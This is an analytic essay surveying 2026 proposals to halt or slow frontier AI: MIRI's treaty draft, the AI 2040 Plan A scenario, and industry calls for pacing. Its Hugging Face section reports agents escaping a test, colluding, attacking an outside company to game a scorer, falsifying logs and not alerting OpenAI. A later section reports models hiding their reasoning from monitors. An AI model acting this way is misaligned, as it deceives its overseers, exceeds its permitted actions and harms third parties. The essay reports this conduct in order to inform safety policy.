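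The draft relies on people as well as satellites to uncover such projects. Members would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, and anybody working on a secret superintelligence might have personal reasons to report it. A country could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, to begin within 24 hours of approval. But the Council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The Baruch Plan tried to rule out this kind of veto in 1946. A refusal would at least alert the other side, and both countries would continue to gather their own intelligence.

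Scher and colleagues do not promise that this would be enough. They expect that leaders may one day have to choose between accepting the danger of a secret project and accepting the danger of leaving the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

### War over enforcement

Members could not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the facilities. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not seize territory or overthrow a government. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and other countries could still attack it if it resumed dangerous work.

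The obvious objection is that enforcing a halt by military force could start a war, possibly a nuclear one. Yudkowsky accepted that risk in TIME. When some readers thought he was recommending nuclear strikes, he replied that he meant conventional attacks on data centres, even in a country that threatened nuclear retaliation. He argued that nations should announce in advance what they would attack, because uncertainty about this had helped to start both world wars. Scher and colleagues make the threat of military action explicit for a similar reason, and hope that the threat will make such action unnecessary.

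Governments have attacked dangerous facilities before. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. These cases suggest that members of an AI treaty could enforce a halt on weaker countries, but they show little about what would happen if China, Russia or the United States broke it.

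The draft also allows a member to attack if it judges for itself that there is "credible evidence" of a violation. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but the country under attack might not consider it justified, and a non-member would not have made that promise.

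Whether a small chance of nuclear war is acceptable depends heavily on how likely catastrophe is without a halt.

### When the halt would end

The treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have solved problems for years, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. A cautious, internationally monitored project would then continue development. Leaders might also want to deal with mass unemployment and the concentration of power first.

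These conditions are stricter about technical evidence than those in the 2025 Statement, but they do not include public support. They are only suggestions, and meeting them would not automatically end the treaty. The Council would have to agree to change it, so either founding member could prolong the halt. On the person-affecting view in Bostrom's model, a longer halt could deprive most people alive today of their chance of a much longer life.

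Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially. They prefer to prepare for a halt lasting decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is and leaders could still end a long halt early. They consider it irresponsible to rely on AI to solve alignment during a short pause, since an AI weak enough to be safe might not be able to solve it quickly. Results from 2026 weaken their case somewhat, because AI agents have made real progress on measurable alignment faults, though not yet on problems whose answers people cannot check.

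### Starting without enough political support

Scher and colleagues admit that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect that to change once leaders understand the danger, and argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade them. Their expectation may be optimistic, since Trump still described AI as a race in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for more oversight. Some supporters of a slowdown also expect a halt would eventually collapse.

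MIRI's draft therefore includes a hypothetical path that starts with cheaper steps:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems once a year and notify each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits on training and research and test ways of checking them.
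4. They bring the full treaty into force with other countries.
5. The world works on alignment and the other problems that stand in the way of safe superintelligence.
6. Once people have solved those problems, they build it.

Arms control has often developed this way, and the early steps would be useful even if the later ones never came. Each government would learn more about where the other's chips are and get practice in checking the other's claims. But during the first three stages, AI would continue to improve and more chips would spread around the world. Scher and colleagues give both as reasons not to wait.

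The early stages have some support in Washington. Roll Call reports that during President Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", but not for a halt.

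## AI 2040: Plan A, a slowdown verified by the United States and China

Governments that want more time for safety research could slow AI development rather than stop it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to slow development and superintelligence arrives in 2040. In the post announcing the scenario, also titled *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) give 2030 as the date for superintelligence without a deal and call the plan the least bad one they know of.

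The group's previous scenario, AI 2027, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and critics complained that it did not say what anyone should do. The group wrote Plan A in response. It calls the plan primarily a recommendation and does not expect governments to adopt it, but it tries to predict what would happen if they did. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government makes only good decisions in it, while other countries follow their own interests, even if that means trying to thwart the United States.

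### Testing a policy by writing out the story

"AI 2040: Plan A" calls its method "scenario scrutiny". Someone who favours a policy writes down, step by step, a plausible course of events in which it succeeds. This is often difficult, and the writer learns that the policy is less likely to work, or has worse side effects, than the summary suggested. In the paper's view, people in AI policy rarely do this because it exposes faults in their own proposals, and because doing it for a rival's proposal takes a lot of work for little reward. The paper compares the method to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan.

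Plan A gives an example of the problems this method can uncover. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, named three aims: to buy time, to make AI research public, and to let many companies and countries catch up with the leaders. These aims alone would leave a huge overhang of chips if the deal collapsed, so the plan has a fourth aim, to make progress reversible.

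Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on. The objection is fair, so the scenario is more useful for judging how a deal might work than whether anyone would make one. According to thezvi, Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts for the authors, complains that readers cannot tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. The authors point to a supplement that separates the two. One of them, Larsen (2026), invites people in *Plan A*, a list of open questions, to write competing scenarios for other plans, since nobody has yet published one in similar depth.

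### The deal and the first pause

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the United States proposes joint regulation to China the following year. Alexander thinks China could plausibly agree, because its leaders would also fear losing control of events and because China is behind, so it would benefit from an enforced agreement that kept the two countries level.

The two governments do not trust each other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. They begin by declaring their AI chips. Inspectors can track new chips from the few factories that make them. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records can be used to find many of the others. AI 2040: Plan A estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of all existing chips. Each government would then move its chips to licensed data centres that the other could inspect.

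A country could use the remaining 1.5% for a secret project. According to Alexander, the team calculates that such a project would need more than ten years to reach rapid recursive self-improvement. Larsen says team members had different intuitions about secret projects and are still quite uncertain.

The next step is a worldwide pause in training. Companies may run the models they already have, so customers keep their services, but nobody may train a new one. Inspectors can enforce this because training a model uses hardware differently from running one, which MIRI's draft halt treaty also relies on. Kokotajlo wants engineers to develop kits that would restrict existing data centres to running models. AI 2040 estimates that the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Alexander expects the technology to take one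 or two years to develop, which is a reason to start before governments need it.

Even under a ban on training, a secret project could improve its own model by training it on a legal model's answers, a technique called distillation. Larsen wants better ways to limit these gains. In the story, the participating countries let training resume in January 2030 because they are confident they can prevent the theft of model weights. Larsen says they could wait longer if they were not confident, but they would eventually have to agree on whether theft is preventable.

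### Total research transparency

When training resumes, companies have to make their research public, including their models' architecture and the methods they use to train and align them. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes this "total research transparency" as letting everyone see anything that one AI researcher can see and run any experiment that one researcher can run. Customers' conversations stay private. The weights stay secret, even from the researchers, because a secret project could use them and because anyone could remove a published model's safeguards against helping to make biological weapons.

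Each country regulates its own companies, but every country can see what the others are doing and negotiate a ban on anything that alarms it. Companies may be allowed to study a dangerous new algorithm but not to use it. "AI 2040: Plan A" also predicts that publishing research will weaken the race, since a company gains little from a discovery that its rivals can copy at once.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which had recently spent months gathering information from AI companies for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. She says the investigators had little freedom. Every question needed an obvious connection to misalignment. METR could ask whether a model reasons in a form that people cannot read, but it could not ask for a detailed description of how a company trains its models, so it had little chance of discovering a danger nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed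 the answers, and the companies could remove anything they wanted. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence.

Cotra writes that with total transparency, outside scientists could discuss their ideas with anyone they liked and investigate whatever looked odd. Checking that a company followed the rules would be almost trivial, because experts at rival companies could see a breach as it happened. Outsiders would also be much more likely to notice if a company tried to train a secret loyalty into a model that governments or armies depend on.

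But Cotra considers this "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up very valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system of outside auditing, which METR is developing. She thinks auditors can achieve a lot, but that without total transparency, it would be harder to know whether people can trust powerful AI. METR ran into this obstacle again in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

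### Mutually assured compute destruction

Companies build enormous numbers of new chips under Plan A. To stop anyone from using them in a new race, the United States puts its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. If the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces would try to seize China's data centres, and China would destroy them to prevent their capture. The United States would have the same reason to destroy its data centres in Mongolia.

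*AI 2040: Plan A* calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. It places the data centres in other countries so that a government could disable them without attacking its rival's territory and starting a world war.

Each country would also keep its older chips in storage, out of the other's reach. By 2040 the United States would have less than twice as much compute as China. If both sides destroyed their new chips, it would have about ten times as much, roughly its advantage before the deal.

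### Slow scaling until 2040

In the early 2030s, both countries raise the permitted level of AI capability at the same time and by the same amount. The deal holds back improvements in algorithms, so most of the progress comes from more chips. In the mid-2030s the countries pause again, once AI can outperform top human experts.

Few people would experience the plan as a slowdown. "AI 2040: Plan A" forecasts that output will be growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and in its scenario countries limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Everyone receives a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. thezvi finds the economic forecasts too optimistic but thinks the plan would still make sense with much slower growth.

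Around 2040, when experts are very confident that the AIs are aligned, people give them the final say over the most dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons. Human leaders continue to decide everyday policy. The AIs then build superintelligence. Alexander says this step comes quickly only to suit the story, and that people should let the AIs take until 2100 if they need that long to be sure it is safe. Ngo and thezvi would prefer a slower handover, and thezvi says the authors would too.

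### What the extra decade is for

Kokotajlo does not think people could solve alignment in a few months, even with the help of expert-level AI. Besides the danger of hidden faults, he expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and redo some of their work. Safe methods may also take longer to carry out. He thinks even ten years would probably be too short if people did all the research themselves, but he finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion honest AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people.

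Under Plan A, developers first rely on precautions against a misaligned model, as in Google DeepMind's approach. They keep models in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor the models, and testers keep attacking the defences to find weaknesses. Meanwhile, developers use interpretability and better training to produce expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though not yet guaranteed to stay that way in every situation. Those AIs then search for designs that people can understand thoroughly or even prove safe.

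The authors give more technical detail in an alignment roadmap, which they call a very rough draft. They wrote it for a harsher situation than Plan A, in which a responsible company is only one to 12 months ahead of its rivals. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* divides it into four phases:

1. Preparation lasts until AI speeds up the work of AI research about threefold.
2. AI then becomes capable enough for scheming to be a serious danger, but also very useful for safety research. Developers try to limit the danger and get as much good work as possible out of their models.
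3. The company pauses and uses most of its lead to make its AIs trustworthy.
4. The company hands over to the AIs, which develop their own successors and make the strategic decisions.

By default, the third phase begins when AIs are just capable enough to take over all the safety work, assuming developers can align them. The company would get less help from weaker AIs if it paused earlier, and would take more risk for little gain if it paused later, because people would still need time to understand the research before relying on it. The company should hand over the work only to AIs likely to make their successors more aligned, wise and competent than themselves.

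*AI 2040* says that with a lead of a year or less, an AI takeover is arguably still the most likely outcome. Plan A would give people years for the third phase, and they could extend the pause indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. But more time would not by itself prevent the shared mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues fear. In a discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, a co-author concedes that it may be very difficult to make AIs philosophically competent enough for the handover, and wishes the team had thought about this more carefully. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A.

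### Plan A or a halt

The authors compare Plan A with four other ways the United States could respond:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| A | Makes a deal with China to slow down together |
| B | Sabotages rival projects, especially China's, to gain time |
| C | Lets its leading developers spend their lead on safety |
| D | Races to superintelligence |
| S | Seeks a shutdown of all frontier AI development |

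According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, *AI 2040* considers Plan D the most likely, at 25% to 50%. It does not expect the leading company to have much of a lead or to slow down on its own, which counts against Plan C. It is more sympathetic to Plan S and says that plan might be better than Plan A.

According to AI 2040, Plan S is better if a deal would last and stronger AI would either add little to safety research or be too dangerous to use. Plan A is better if a deal would be fragile and people could safely use stronger AI to speed up the research.

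"AI 2040: Plan A" argues that a halt could easily collapse within about a decade and lead to another dangerous race. Alexander notes that the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A long halt would also give secret projects more time, and better chips and algorithms would gradually weaken any limit on compute.

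Friedman cites the authors' own estimate that Plan A's deal would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the danger is the same every year, that is about 6.3% a year, and

chance that the deal survives t years = 0.52^(t/10)

The chance of lasting ten years is 52%, falling to 20% for 25 years and 4% for 50. MIRI wants to prepare for a halt of several decades, and a halt with the same yearly risk would probably fail long before the end of that period. But Plan A would also have only about an even chance of lasting until 2040.

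The risk might well differ between the two plans. Plan A would give people a large and growing income to protect, which could make them support the deal, whereas a halt would require them to go without those benefits. But Plan A would also bring many countries close to superintelligence, which would make cheating more tempting. The version of Plan S that AI 2040 favors makes the choice less stark, because it would stop progress for several years while the world works out a safe way to continue, and then let it resume. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

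### Dry tinder

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares Plan A to stopping a fire outside a city and then building huge structures out of dry wood to study it. The plan would multiply the world's AI compute by about 100 between 2030 and 2033, and by about another 100 by 2040. Davidson takes from the authors an estimate that each tenfold increase makes recursive self-improvement about five times faster, so

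speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold increases)

This comes to 25 times in 2033 (5²) and about 600 times in 2040 (5⁴). Larsen currently estimates that a tenfold cut in compute makes the process six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. The table applies this range to a process that would have taken a year without the extra chips.

| Effect of each tenfold increase | If the deal fails in 2033 | If it fails in 2040 |
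|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times faster | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 times faster | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 8 times faster | 6 days | 2 hours |

The shortest times are doubtful because nobody has evidence about such large increases, and more chips can't speed up some experiments beyond a certain point. But even a month would leave governments little time to react. A country that expected its rival to cheat would be tempted to cheat first.

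The threat to destroy data centres would therefore have to be credible and quick to carry out. Davidson fears that inspectors might need several days to detect a violation, especially if the cheating country used millions of expert AIs to look for flaws in the monitoring. That country could copy its AI models' weights to another site, or send troops to defend its data centres, before its rival acted.

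Davidson worries most that if one side cheated, the other would choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because the fear of retaliation discourages a first strike. Under Plan A, if the United States cheated, the same fear would discourage China from destroying American data centres, because it would lose its own too. The strikes would also have to destroy both sides' chip factories and robots, which could otherwise replace the data centres quickly, and by then that would mean destroying most of the economy. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck the world economy.

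Davidson leans towards freezing the supply of chips first and letting algorithms improve slowly. This also has drawbacks, because secret projects could steal better algorithms more easily than data centres, and smaller, more efficient models may reason in ways people cannot read. But governments could add chips later if this approach proved unsafe, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. Larsen agrees that limiting compute would be easier to enforce and would like to see a scenario about it. Someone who worked on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* suggests a similar plan in the LessWrong discussion of the scenario, and thinks that in many cases it would gain 15 to 30 years by itself.

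How much the dry tinder matters depends on what would happen without a deal. Davidson accepts that if an immediate race were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster race later could hardly be worse. If the risk were only 10% because a shortage of chips would slow AI down, a failed Plan A could greatly increase it. But people would start the later race knowing more about alignment, which might matter more than its speed.

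### An algorithm that needs few chips

One reader in the LessWrong discussion feared that researchers would find and publish an algorithm efficient enough for superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on chips useless. The reader wanted criminal penalties for sharing such knowledge. MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research.

A commenter on thezvi's post replied that sudden leaps of this kind, which work with far less compute than frontier models use, have been rare. The commenter saw no reason why Plan A would make them more common. But the plan involves billions of expert-level AIs doing research, so past experience may be a poor guide. Much would depend on how well people could keep those AIs working on safety.

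Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could use it without the other finding out. The deal would then last only if both were too afraid to run it. One of the authors added that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, but was open to restrictions if they had enough political support and someone found a way to limit the harm.

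### Human judgement and safety incentives

Monitoring can provide evidence, but people still have to interpret it and decide how to respond. In many of the possible failures that "AI 2040: Plan A" describes, the monitoring works but people make bad decisions. Regulators defer too much to the companies, officials approve a weak safety argument because they want it to be true, or a leader decides to push ahead and dares the world to stop him.

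The threat of compute destruction might deter cheating, but it would not correct an honest mistake or wishful thinking. Transparency would help more, because rival companies would have the expertise and the motive to challenge a weak safety argument. But transparency could fail too if every country wanted the next increase in capability. Even careful experts disagree about safety evidence, as METR and Anthropic did in 2026.

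The plan could also leave companies with too little reason to work on safety. Requiring them to publish everything is meant to remove the profit from keeping a better algorithm secret, but it would do the same for safety methods, and the plan succeeds only if somebody solves alignment. The capability limit would restore some of the incentive, since companies could not sell stronger models until regulators accepted that they were safe. Each company might still wait for the others to do the expensive research, so governments would probably have to pay for much of it.

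### Whether Washington or Beijing would sign

Many critics reject the plan because they do not expect superintelligence soon. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, considers this the main disagreement. He thinks the critics are right if AI is an ordinary technology, but that their position makes no sense if superintelligence is possible by 2030. He does not know which is true, so he suggests that both sides agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to a slowdown. thezvi likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have ignored many earlier warning signs.

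The economist Maxwell Tabarrok asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making the models of 2026 safe. Larsen replies that Plan A would let AI quickly reach the level of top experts and pause development only then. Ramez Naam thinks the plan's controls violate at least the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for speech and privacy, and calls the plan a well-intentioned recipe for authoritarianism. thezvi answers that Naam compares the plan with a world in which unrestricted AI development happens to go well.

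AI 2040: Plan A predicts strong opposition from the leading US AI companies. They would lose their secrets and their chance to dominate the industry, and the US government would give up much of its lead. Davidson fears that if the deal then collapsed, China could win the resulting race and a single dictator might rule the world, although he thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would increase this risk.

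One critic whom thezvi cites thinks China would accept equality in AI but not a deal that preserves American superiority, and another expects the United States to insist on staying ahead. If both are right, no deal would satisfy both countries. Other governments would also have to cooperate, and Canadian voters might object to hosting thousands of Chinese data centres, particularly if Canada was chosen because American forces could easily seize them there. thezvi admits that an agreement would be difficult but notes that governments have often made deals that looked impossible until a crisis. The pandemic lockdowns of 2020 would have seemed just as unlikely a few months earlier.

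Kokotajlo contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which threaten a country's enemies far more than the country that owns them. He thinks AI is more likely than not to turn on its makers under present conditions, and that slowing down would therefore protect the United States as well as being a concession to China. Baruch and Gromyko could not make that argument in 1946, but it will persuade only leaders who believe AI could escape their control.

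The authors gave Plan A only a 3% to 15% chance of happening. In late July, Rodriguez and Cox estimated a 5% to 20% chance of Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress. The group published tentative proposals for American regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

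## The AI companies' call to slow down in 2026

The AI Futures Project expected the leading American AI companies to oppose Plan A. But in July 2026, the month it published the plan, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to help make a slowdown possible. Two months later, several of the industry's most powerful executives said they wanted to slow down.

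### The July statement

The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can learn to understand or control it. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow all frontier AI development at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

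The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down. People who wanted an immediate slowdown could therefore sign alongside people who only wanted the option of one later, and the companies did not have to give anything up. Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow a "deadly race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

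Asking for the tools first makes sense if there is time to build them. Alexander estimated that Plan A's verification equipment would take one or two years.

### The Hugging Face incident

Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not directed the attack and did not notice it for several days. The company later let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine the records at its offices for six days. The three published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

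OpenAI had given tens of thousands of AI agents a difficult hacking test and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received an impossible task by mistake, so they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

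AI agents had cheated for higher scores before, but the scale and the cooperation were new. Some agents coordinated the work of hundreds of others. Some risked failing their own task so that the group could learn from the attempt. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, yet more than 90% of those active on their message board at the time quickly joined it. They also tried to falsify records of their actions, and succeeded in small ways in about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that a handful considered telling OpenAI what was happening, but none did.

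The investigation covered about a week of activity. There was so much material that the researchers relied on AI to read it, and the AI sometimes missed evidence or made confident mistakes. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

Ordinary carelessness was partly to blame for the attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. A more careful company might have stopped in time. But in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026), researchers say that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI first treated the attack mainly as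 a security failure, but in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it attributes the attack to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gave a more alarming personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case of cheating involved a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. Compared with those cases, she wrote, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thought that within six months, agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. She considered it plausible that such agents would then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until they controlled its research. She feared that if agents hid their tracks better, there might not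 be another warning as clear as this attack.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), other researchers think that calling the agents "rogue" makes them sound too human, since they were pursuing a goal that people had set. This is a fair criticism of the word, but it is less reassuring about the danger, because the agents attacked an outside company just for a test score.

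### Amodei's reasons and his three steps

Public disagreement inside the companies grew in early September. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that Pachocki thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

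On 12 September, four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. It did little damage, but he thought a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

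The forecast is a personal judgement about what a swarm could do, and even its earliest date is March 2027. Cotra studied the same incident and then forecast a similar timescale for a different ability, so the two forecasts are not independent evidence.

Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company gives outside inspectors lasting access similar to that of its employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
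2. Coordination among democracies. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. According to ABC News, this could mean waivers from the US government.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments as far as they can, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

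Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI soon promised to do the same. The other steps depend on evaluators, because a company has little reason to hold back if it cannot tell whether its rivals are holding back too. Amodei admitted that outsiders need more than a company's own account. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

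Pacing, as Amodei used the term, would give companies enough time to align and safeguard each model and let outside evaluators confirm that they had done so. Training and technical progress would continue, and he expected that progress to still feel fast.

### What developers would do with the extra time

Amodei saw little point in the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter requested, because nobody could tell him what developers would do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He thought trying to learn about dangerous AI from them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the danger if they had an extra year or two before AI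 reached critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment.

Good evidence supports the first half of this argument. Reward-seeking was hard to see in early o3, and nobody could have observed hundreds of agents organising a deception in 2023, when models could barely act as agents. Kutasov and colleagues needed models that would commit blackmail in a fictional test before they could find training that prevented it.

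But a delay has uses besides alignment experiments. The tools that the July signatories asked for, such as ways to check what other developers are doing, can be developed without studying a model that can deceive people. Governments could have started on them in 2023 and would now be closer to having them. Amodei himself counts public debate among the benefits of slowing down today, and people could have had that debate in 2023 too.

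If researchers have almost endless things to learn from existing models, they do not need stronger ones yet, which also supports a longer stop than Amodei wants. Anyone who favours continuing has to show that the next models would teach researchers something important that today's cannot, or rely on other reasons, such as the benefits of AI and competition with China.

How much a year or two would achieve depends on how fast alignment research progresses. The table uses the assumption from Bostrom's model that research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year.

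| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Removed after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 30% | 16% | 30% | 51% |
| 50% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

Amodei's claim is right if one of the faster rates is roughly correct. Nobody has measured the rate, and the available evidence is mixed and concerns narrower questions.

AI agents made quick progress in 2026 on alignment faults that researchers can score. If the trends Jaffe and Sherburn found continued for another year, models would use compute in AI research 16 times as efficiently, but the quality of their results would improve by only about 74%. Neither figure measures how much safer the next model will be. Pacing would probably also slow both trends, because developers would hold back the same models they want to use for safety research.

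Stronger models are also harder to observe, as Lindsey warned. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites sources who said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Safety researchers may therefore have better models to study than in 2023, but be less able to study them by reading their reasoning, which is one of the best methods they have.

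Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown of a year or two is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he writes that making the risk very small would require many years, even if AI speeds up safety research. This is also a judgement rather than a measurement. His position is closer to Amodei's than it looks, because Amodei claimed in September that extra time could greatly reduce the risk, and a greatly reduced risk can still be one that most people would refuse to take.

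### Support, and the charge of self-interest

Other executives backed Amodei within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct but the details still needed work. None of them committed to a particular speed in these messages, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety by themselves.

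David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI czar until March, suspected that the call to slow down was a bid for "regulatory capture", which means getting the government to write rules that favour the companies it regulates. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily if they were serious, arguing that they were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to an approval process that would replace product liability, and he questioned METR's independence, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

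Some on the left were also suspicious. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Curi and colleagues report that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to work for the opposite.

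The companies have something to gain from a slowdown. A shared limit on the pace of development would tend to preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began, and a large company can afford an approval process more easily than a new competitor. A warning about the power of AI can also advertise it, and Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay.

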